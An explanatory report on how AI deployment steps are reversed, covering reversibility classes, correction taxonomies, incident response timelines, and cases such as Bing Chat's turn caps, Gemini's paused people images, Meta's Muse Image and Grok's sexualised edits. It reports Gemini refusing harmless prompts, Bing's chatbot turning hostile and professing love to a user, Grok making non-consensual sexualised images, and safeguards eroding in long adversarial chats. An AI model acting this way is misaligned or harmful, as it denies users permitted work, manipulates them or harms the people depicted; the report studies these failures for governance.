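# Which AI deployment steps can be undone, and what rollbacks after incidents restore

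## What counts as undoing a deployment step

An AI deployment is reversible to the extent that a company can undo a change that gave more people access to its AI system or gave the system more to do. Companies usually make such changes one at a time. A chatbot may open to a few thousand testers and then to the public, and later gain longer conversations, image generation, a new underlying model or integration into other companies' software. When a step goes wrong, the company may reverse part of it. Microsoft shortened Bing Chat conversations in 2023, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

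A widening step is any change that makes an AI system available to more people, in more places or for more uses, or that gives it more features or permissions. A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a system already in use, from blocking one user to shutting the whole system down. Every correction changes what happens next, but it may not restore the situation that existed before the step.

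### The parts of a deployed model

A product such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a trained model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds. Commercial developers usually keep the file on servers they own or rent. Users send text to the model over the internet and receive text back, but never receive a copy of the file.

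The developer combines the model with other parts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the model receives before each conversation. Product features include web search, image generation, a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next, and tools that let the model send an email or edit a file. Users reach the resulting system through an app or a website, and partners through an application programming interface (API), which lets a partner's software send requests to the model and use the answers in its own product. Someone using a partner's product may not know whose model it uses.

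A developer can widen any of these parts. New weights change the product's behaviour for every user, and an edit to the system prompt can do the same without retraining. A new feature adds a use or a permission, while a higher message allowance increases the quantity of use. Opening the service to another country or a younger age group adds people. Partners carry the model into settings that the developer cannot easily observe, and some hold their own copy of the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) urges developers to require such partners to comply with any later correction. The widest step is to publish the weights for anyone to download.

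Steps of the same kind also differ in size. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), an economic model of release timing, distinguishes a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a little extra training or a price change, from a "pivot" to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. Buhai assumes this difference and does not measure it, but the distinction is a useful reminder that not every "new version" is the same step.

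### Switching off, restoring, and what remains

Undoing a deployment step can mean switching it off, restoring the earlier state, or leaving no trace of the episode. A hypothetical case in O'Brien and colleagues shows how much these can differ. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. The higher limit makes a kind of autonomous agent practical for the first time, and startups build products on these agents. Journalists discover that political opponents of a small country's government are using such agents in a campaign to destabilise the government, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company reimposes an hourly limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on a list drawn up in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit some months later.

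In this example, the switch successfully reimposes the limit on prompts but only partly restores the earlier state. There are now startups whose products stop running under the limit, and limiting future prompts cannot retrieve a stolen trade secret.

Restoration means bringing back the earlier state. Compensation means making up for a change that nobody can reverse exactly, with a refund, a correction or a substitute. Residue is what remains after a widening step is reversed, such as copied outputs, habits, broken products and knowledge people have gained.

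Even the technical part of restoration involves more than putting an old file back. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the full recovery package may include the previous configuration, tool and API versions, feature flags (settings that turn functions on and off), the rules for routing requests, and information on whether stored memories are compatible with the older system. If the system has written to outside systems, recovery may also need compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset the old ones, as a refund offsets a charge. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats a rollback as partial until cached data, inherited adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and downstream agents have all passed tests for leftover influence. Both works concern agents that modify themselves, where one bad change can affect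 many later ones. An ordinary chatbot has fewer ways to carry a bad change forward, though it too may keep memories and caches.

Compensation appears to be rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository of AI harms. Those responsible made some kind of statement in 51% of cases and withdrew a product or feature in 4%. Compensation came up in 6%. The repository relies mainly on public sources such as news articles, so it will miss private settlements. A language model did the large-scale coding, with 87% accuracy on the type of action. That is too imprecise to distinguish 4% from 6%, but it hardly explains why both figures are so far below 51%.

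### Exact restoration and the classes R0 to R4

A stricter definition of undoing comes from research on single actions by AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- There is a full record of the prior state, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
- Whoever does the restoring already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
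- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can supply the record and still leave the other two conditions unmet.

Waghmare and Sufi define five classes of action and apply them to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. A tool that only reads data belongs in class R0. Delivering a message to outsiders belongs in class R4 even if the sender can later delete it, because the recipients may already have read it.

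| Class | What recovery involves | Tools in the registry | Label kept in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | The prior state is on record, the actor can write it back, and no outsider has observed the change | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
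| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 | 30 of 34 |

More than half of the 203 tools outside R0 carry the irreversible label. The labels are draft judgments the researchers made with AI assistance, and the check on them was weak. Sufi alone reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and 75 of the 148 completed ratings matched the registry. Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading that as an accuracy rate, because some of the proposed ratings contained mistakes. Still, 67 of the 73 disagreements moved a tool to a less reversible class. R1 had the lowest agreement, with one of its 31 tools keeping its label. Part of the disagreement was over who might have observed a change and who could reverse it, and a claim of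 exact restoration depends on both.

The same researchers ran experiments in which a technically perfect restoration did damage. In one, an agent edited a file and then a second writer edited it too. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A method that tried to remove only the agent's change preserved the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state but destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. Reversing a model's deployment step could do similar damage, because users and partners keep building things after the step.

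Waghmare and Sufi wrote the scale for single tool calls, and they neither propose nor test applying it to whole deployments. A developer can keep its old weights and settings, and it normally controls its own servers. But users of any public product will have seen the model's answers and acted on some of them, so on a strict reading no step that widens public access is ever R1. Waghmare and Sufi also class an action by its least reversible effect. Under that rule, a single leaked secret would put an entire deployment in R4, and the scale would no longer distinguish between deployments. It is more informative to class each effect of a step separately. A changed server setting may come close to R1, while an image that strangers have copied is R4.

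### Five families of deployment correction

For whole deployments, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, drew up a systematic list of ways to reverse a step, grouped into five families. They took their procedure from incident response in cybersecurity and much of the list from an earlier catalogue of safety controls by Toby Shevlane and colleagues.

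- User-based restrictions determine who may use the system. OpenAI's blocking of users in Italy is an example.
- Access frequency limits determine how much people may use it, for instance through a ceiling on prompts per hour.
- Capability or feature restrictions take away something the system can do. A developer might filter out any output that resembles the genome of a virus, or reset a conversation after a certain number of exchanges.
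- Use case restrictions rule out certain purposes, such as applications in which a failure could cause serious harm.
- Shutdown removes the model altogether. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it produced false statements.

O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that Tay and Galactica were easy cases because neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more software came to rely on it.

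Three everyday terms do not correspond exactly to entries in the list. A usage cap limits how much or how long people may use a system, so it covers both hourly limits and conversation resets. A feature pause switches off one function while the rest of the product keeps running. A version rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model and has no entry in the taxonomy. O'Brien and colleagues mention it mainly as a fallback for customers who lose access to a newer model, and add that a developer may also have to withdraw older versions if it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem.

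O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containment from remediation. Containment is a quick, partial fix that reduces harm while the developer prepares the full correction, and remediation corrects the underlying fault. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, disabling the account is containment. Once the design has circulated, containment of that incident has failed, although tighter access may still prevent the next one. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because these measures require the developer to control access to the model.

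*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) identifies unanswered questions of feasibility in all five families of the scheme. There is no settled method for shutting a model down without disrupting the services that depend on it, and any correction that alters or removes a model conflicts with the stability that researchers need to repeat one another's experiments. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. This rule is hard to follow for a successful API, because customers build on it expecting to rely on it.

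The commercial tools are also incomplete. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a full set of controls for a hosted platform, which would include documented procedures for slowing access, suspending one customer, withdrawing a model version after notice and closing the platform. Four vendors offer such a set, but only partially.

Noticing a problem also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that monitoring is useful only if it reliably leads to a timely response, such as restricted access or a rollback. It reports that few recorded incidents produce any visible corrective action, and lists emergency protocols for rollbacks among the possible ways forward. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions both a return to a previous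 version and, as a last resort, full removal from the market. The reviewers objected that the framework was unclear about exactly what would trigger either.

### Four intervals

How much harm a faulty step does, and how much its reversal costs, depends on four stretches of time:

- The time to detect runs from the first harm until the developer learns of it.
- The time to decide runs from then until someone with authority orders a correction.
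- The time to carry out the correction ends when the change has reached every affected user.
- The time to bring the function back ends when users again have what the correction took from them, or an adequate substitute.

Harm from the fault can accumulate during the first three periods. During the fourth, people who were using the system properly bear most of the burden.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, dividing each into detection, triage (finding the right team), diagnosis and mitigation. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. Generative-AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average, though Microsoft withheld the absolute figures.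 Among the serious incidents analysed in depth, engineers mitigated 15.2% by rollback and 7.6% by a code fix, because under time pressure they preferred the quickest remedy.

Most of those serious incidents were slow service or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a model that was otherwise running normally, and users often spotted and reported these cases. The study is therefore better evidence of how fast the technical systems work than of how soon a company notices that its chatbot has begun to flatter or mislead people. For such faults, detection may well be the longest of the first three intervals.

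An episode from June 2026 shows how different the intervals can be. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier (an automatic filter) to block a known way around the model's safeguards. The withdrawal took minutes or hours, while restoring the service took 19 days. Throughout that time Anthropic had the models but lacked the authority to put them back in service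 by itself, which is the second of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully sets out when operation may resume. In a separate analysis, two language models independently coded 1,213 incidents, and about 80% involved no stop. Where a stop was possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents.

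### Widening steps, switches and expected residue

The table is a hypothesis, suggested by the distinctions above, about what to expect from each kind of widening step. A row is wrong if the switch does not work in practice, if the earlier state returns in full, or if the last column omits something important that remains.

| Widening step | Switch that reverses it | Residue to expect |
|---|---|---|
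| More users, countries or age groups | Blocking users, or limiting access to an approved list | What those people have already seen and done; reliance on the service |
| Longer conversations or higher message allowances | Usage cap | Attachment and routines that formed under the looser limit |
| A new feature | Feature pause | Outputs already copied elsewhere; lost function for legitimate users |
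| Permission to act in other systems | Withdrawal of the tool or credential | Messages sent, files changed and payments made |
| A new model version | Version rollback | Decisions that people took on the newer version's advice; work that no longer fits the older one; attachment to the version that disappears |
| Regular use in skilled work | Withdrawal of access | Weakened skills, and work routines that assume the model's help |
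| Partner integrations through an API | Suspending a partner, or withdrawing a version after notice | Broken products, and the cost of moving to another model |
| Weights in a partner's hands | Contractual duty to comply with corrections | Any copy that the partner keeps running |
| Published weights | None for copies already downloaded | Copies that anyone can go on running and modifying |

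## Usage caps and the Bing Chat turn limits of 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Testers could chat for as long as they liked. Ten days later, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, then gradually raised the limit over more than three months.

### From launch to cap

In long conversations, the chatbot's replies could turn emotional or hostile. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, described an exchange in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. According to Fortune (2023), it called itself Sydney, told Roose it loved him and said his marriage was unhappy.

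Microsoft responded on February 15 with a post on its first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company had not intended. It suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On February 17, Microsoft capped use at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one user message and one reply.

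Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, pointed to an early warning in a public support thread of November 23, 2022, where someone testing an earlier version reported a very similar conversation. Willison guessed that nobody on the responsible teams had seen it. Microsoft later explained, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, that internal testing would not typically produce such long sessions. In Roose's column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called such behaviour impossible to discover in the lab. Even if he was right, the November report came from a user and could have revealed the behaviour. Microsoft introduced the cap 86 days after that report, but only two days after publicly describing the problem, so most of the delay was probably in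 detection.

### How the cap works

According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each time a user writes to Bing, the system sends the model the new message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. The model continues from this text, so a strange or hostile exchange early in a session can influence every later reply. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, told Willison that the company had missed one way the model could fail. After users wrote rude or odd statements for several turns, the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of answering.

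The session cap prevents the long conversations in which the model failed, without retraining. After the fifth turn, the chatbot accepts no more messages until the user clicks a broom icon, which clears the context and starts a new conversation.

Once a person reached the daily cap of 50 turns, the chatbot stopped answering until the next day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*. This limited a person's total use but still allowed ten full sessions.

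Microsoft had reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more turns, and it set the cap at five. The margin made the cap safer, but it also ruled out sessions of 6 to 14 turns, which the company had not described as faulty.

The chatbot also began refusing personal questions, including "How are you?", the same week the cap was introduced, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* noted. Microsoft published no count of bad replies before and after February 17, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of any improvement came from the cap.

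### How many people a five-turn cap affected

Microsoft announced the cap in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, writing that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If "messages" includes the chatbot's replies, 50 messages make 25 turns, five times the new limit, so the 1% excludes conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the cap would also have cut short.

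A more useful figure comes from a Microsoft spokesperson, who told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% or so ran to at least seven full turns, so the cap would have interrupted them, along with an unknown number of conversations that had 11 to 14 messages.

Both figures are shares of conversations, not of users. If each user had ten conversations and one conversation in ten was long, the long ones could all belong to a tenth of the users, or every user could have had one. The figures also count every conversation equally, regardless of its value to the user. Microsoft's first-week post reported that people were using the chat for general discovery and social entertainment, which probably need more turns than a search does.

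### Raising the limits again

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason given in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Long sessions confused the model |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats; the new limit would cover most people's daily use |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Already planned on February 21 |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | None |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 | The system seemed to be coping |
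| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Progress with "quality of experience" |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | None |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | A weekend trial, later made permanent |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | None |

An evidence gate is a condition on test or usage results that a company must meet before its next widening step. The closest thing to one in this sequence was a new tagging system, which Parakhin promised the day after the cap, with a target date of February 23 (OnMSFT, *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week*, 2023). gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) reported that the tags let the model distinguish the user's words from search results and from its own earlier replies. Parakhin said that a new system prompt required the tags, and that more turns required the new prompt.

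This repair addressed a suspected cause, so Microsoft had reason to expect longer sessions to go better. But the condition was only that a component be released, and Microsoft stated no result that it had to achieve. The first increase, to six turns, also came two days before the tags were due.

Later announcements contained little more. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) noted that no blog post accompanied the increase to eight turns. Outsiders had so little information that gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* treated the higher limit itself as a sign that the tagging worked. On March 7, Parakhin said things seemed to be "holding up fine", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023). A day later, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi cited steady progress but gave no figures, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual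 chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023).

The March 13 increase, reported by Neowin (2023), brought sessions back to 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first identified the problem. The return took 24 days. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* then quoted a Microsoft vice president who said the company was testing 20 turns over a weekend "to see how things go". Microsoft kept that limit and raised it to 30 on June 1, as Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported. Microsoft did not say in any of these announcements what results would justify an increase or lead it to reverse one.

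Microsoft may have had such results internally. Its 2023 account of the new Bing describes simulated conversations in which one program plays the user and GPT-4 labels any harmful content, under guidelines that staff refined until its labels agreed well with human ones. Microsoft updated these measurements whenever the product or its safeguards changed, but the account does not connect any score to a turn limit. From the outside, Microsoft seems to have raised the limits in small, careful steps while observing the effects, without making each increase depend on test results. OpenAI later came closer to requiring such evidence. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model, building tests from the failures the company had seen, and restoring limited access after retesting.

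### What the cap restored and what it cost

The cap was a containment measure that Microsoft could adjust quickly and easily. When the session limit fell from eight turns to six by mistake on March 6, Microsoft had mostly restored it by the next day.

Restoration took longer for people who were using the chatbot properly. Within days, many asked for longer chats, partly to search more effectively. At first, even ordinary Bing searches counted against the chat allowance. Users also were not warned that a reset was approaching until Microsoft added a turn counter, about a week after the move to six turns. In the release notes for the counter, Microsoft also wrote that it had loosened some behaviours that had "unnecessarily constrained" replies, which suggests that part of the February clampdown had gone too far.

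The restrictions did not visibly slow Bing's growth. Endicott reported in *Everything new for Bing* that Bing passed 100 million daily active users in the week when the session limit reached ten. That number includes everyone who used the search engine, so it is weak evidence of how the limits affected the minority who wanted long conversations.

The cap had no effect on transcripts that people had already published. By February 24, Willison's collection of the strangest examples had drawn more than a million visitors.

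By September 2023 the limit had largely lost its original purpose. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quoted Parakhin as saying that nobody reached 30 turns and that the cap now served mainly to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation for a new topic.

### Long conversations in newer models

Researchers have since found that long conversations cause more than one kind of failure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reported that 15 models performed 39% worse on average, across six kinds of task, when the details emerged over several turns than when they received everything at once. Models guessed too early and then relied on their guesses. Most of the loss was in reliability, as the gap between a model's best and worst attempts grew. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, traced the drop to models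 misunderstanding what the user wants and reduced it substantially without assuming that the models lacked ability. This suggests that shorter sessions are not the only remedy.

Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three small open-weight models against a persistent hostile user, played by a second copy of the model being tested. One opening request concerned specialised medical advice and the other weapons. An automatic classifier judged 85–100% of first replies safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of 51st replies.

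For every model and request, more than half of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply. A cap of five or six turns would therefore have prevented only the later part, and a determined user could start another session. The test does not show how often ordinary users would see such a decline, since the simulated user was designed to be hostile. In addition, no human checked the classifier's judgments. But the decline continued even when the hostile user's messages became milder, which suggests that the accumulated history was partly responsible.

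*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models part of a transcript and judged the reply each model wrote next. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more earlier messages in the context. Newer models often did better overall, though unevenly. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of replies, against about 50% for GPT-4o, but its rate still rose with longer context. The sample is small, and the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so these percentages do not describe typical use.

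Conversations may also run long partly because of what people talk about. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chat logs from harmed users, found that relational themes such as affection were associated with extremely long conversations. A cap would interrupt these conversations whether the themes lengthen them or the length encourages the themes. It would do less about a single message designed to defeat the safeguards. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists such messages as one of three common sources of drift in a model's character, along with slow escalation by the user and conversations that go wrong because of their content. In its case studies, keeping part of the model's internal activity within a set range reduced harmful replies without shortening the conversation.

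### Caps, reminders and memory in current services

OpenAI has mostly tried to make long conversations safer instead of ending them. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which users can ignore. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

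A forced reset also has a safety drawback that Microsoft did not discuss in 2023. Clearing everything, as Bing's broom icon did, removes the history that confuses a model along with history that might alert it to danger. A request may look harmless without the context of an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary safety notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. In the company's tests across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

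Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, used a hard cap to phase out open-ended chats for minors. In October 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and announced that the limit would shrink until open-ended chats ended for them by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). The company also introduced a new age-assurance system, because a cap for minors works only if the service can tell which users are minors.

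## Switching off one feature, from Gemini's images of people to Meta's Muse Image

On February 22, 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. The chatbot still answered questions and drew other subjects. Google paused the feature within about a day of the public outcry, but took six months to start restoring it.

### How Gemini's images went wrong

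On Wednesday, February 21, social media users began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn the US Founding Fathers as people of colour, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024). Others got similar results for colonial figures and the pope. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* also described racially diverse Nazis and apparent refusals to draw white men at all. Google admitted on Wednesday that the feature was "missing the mark", and on Thursday morning it announced that it was pausing images of people and promised an improved version soon.

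A day later, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, wrongly treating them as sensitive.

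Part of the cause was that Gemini rewrote users' picture requests to add diversity before passing them to the image generator. Platformer gave two reasons for this practice, which OpenAI had also used in ChatGPT. A chatbot often does not know who is asking, so varied pictures are more likely to satisfy the user the first time. Rewriting also offsets skewed training data. Midjourney, an early image generator, tended to answer the prompt "woman" with a slightly sexualised portrait of a white woman. When users asked Gemini for German soldiers of the 1930s, the rewriting made the pictures historically inaccurate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, conceded the following week that Google had applied the idea "too bluntly", according to Carroll.

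### Why Google could switch off people alone

Gemini's chat app produced pictures by sending a text prompt to a separate model, Imagen 2. A check on that prompt can refuse a request for a picture of a person and allow one for a mountain, without changing the model that writes Gemini's text. Raghavan did not say where Google placed its block, so placing it at this step is an inference from how the product was built.

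The separation probably mattered even more for the repair. Google could work on the image model, and eventually replace it, without changing Gemini's written answers. If a single model had produced both text and images, a filter could still have blocked the images, but retraining the model to improve them might also have changed the text.

The pause covered many more prompts than those Gemini had handled badly. Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said historical prompts needed more nuance than open-ended ones, such as a person walking a dog. Google could in principle have blocked only the historical prompts, but that would have required recognising when variety was inappropriate, which the system had failed to do. Checking whether a request involves a person is easier. Microsoft had made a similar choice with Bing when it capped conversations at five turns, well below the length at which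 it had seen trouble.

### The slow return of the feature

On February 26, four days after the pause, Hassabis said that Google planned to restore the feature in the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon*. NBC Boston quoted a fuller version of the remark, which extended the estimate to a "few weeks", but restoring the feature took 26 weeks.

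Axios published *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* on August 28, 2024, 188 days after the pause. Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return over the following days on a newer model, Imagen 3. Subscribers to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise got them first, in an early-access version that started in English. Google excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

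Free users waited longer to generate pictures of people. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that in October they could use Imagen 3 for other subjects, but pictures of people still required Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month after a free trial. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that the function began to appear on some free accounts in early 2025, about a year after the pause.

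Hassabis expected the repair to take weeks, but it took half a year. One likely reason is that Google had no good earlier state to go back to. Removing the instructions for variety would have exposed the stereotypes they were meant to offset. Google needed a system that added variety only where it was appropriate, and it had never had one. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer during the week of the pause that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it.

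Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. In its August announcement, Google mentioned improved evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This is closer to an evidence gate than anything Microsoft announced for Bing's turn limits, because the feature stayed off while the work went on. But Google published no pass mark or results, so outsiders could not tell whether the new version had met a fixed standard or had just seemed good enough.

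The August feature was therefore a substitute for the February one, with a different model, a smaller audience and explicit exclusions. The pause did not affect the pictures already circulating online.

### Meta withdraws one function of Muse Image

Meta reversed a step more quickly and more permanently in July 2026. Its new image generator, Muse Image, let people mention a public Instagram account in a prompt and use its photos as a reference. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), users could do this with any adult's public account and put that person's likeness into their own creations. Meta included these accounts by default, though their holders could opt out.

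Instagram users circulated instructions for opting out, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings, as Veiga reported in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). According to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta announced the launch on July 7 at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time and the withdrawal on July 10 at 3:45 p.m., a little over three days later.

Meta kept everything else in Muse Image. People could still restore old photos, redesign a room, sketch changes on a picture or choose from more than 30 new effects for Instagram Stories. Meta also still planned to bring the generator to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers.

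Meta's function was even easier to isolate than Gemini's. People used it by mentioning an account, so Meta could switch it off without judging what a picture showed. The complaint concerned whose photos people could use and on what terms, so the model didn't need repair and removing the function could be the whole correction. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, described the function as discontinued, and Meta gave no return date.

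The withdrawal removed a convenient way to use a stranger's face, but people may still be able to do it. Muse Image still accepted photos that users uploaded, so someone could presumably save a picture from a public account and upload it. That takes more effort, and Meta no longer presents it as an intended use. How much the extra effort matters depends on how many people would still bother, and Meta gave no usage figures for the three days.

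An AI feature in Google Earth lasted even less time, one day, according to Stan (2026) in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

### Grok's image editing and its several entrances

X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, restricted its chatbot's photo editing in stages in January 2026 but left much of it running. The chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X, and users could ask it to alter a photo. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

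Their conservative estimate was that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65% from a random sample of 20,000 images, using a broader definition that included men and children. The estimates differ by more than a million images, but by either estimate the feature produced abuse on an enormous scale while it stayed on.

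The outcry had begun by January 3, when Fatimah (2026) reported on it in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. On January 8, X imposed its first limit, restricting image generation on X to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. The limit restricted users rather than the function that had caused the harm, which subscribers kept. According to DW, xAI said it wanted to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. The separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without a subscription, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted.

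The following week X announced a technical block on using the Grok account to edit images of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. In places where such images were illegal, it also blocked users from generating them through Grok on X. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website.

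Reuters tested what the Grok chatbot would still produce, in a report carried by the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) in mid-January and in 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The results show that the function was still available, but the sample is small and the reporters chose the prompts themselves, so the fall in Grok's compliance may not reflect any change in the system.

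A feature is separable if its operator can switch it off everywhere people can reach it without disturbing the rest of the product. Rivals refused to make the harmful edits, which suggests that those edits could have been blocked without switching off other image generation. X put its strictest limits on the public account, where the images were most visible and spread most easily. Those limits reduced public posting, which was a large part of the harm, but they didn't help a person whose colleague made a humiliating picture in the app.

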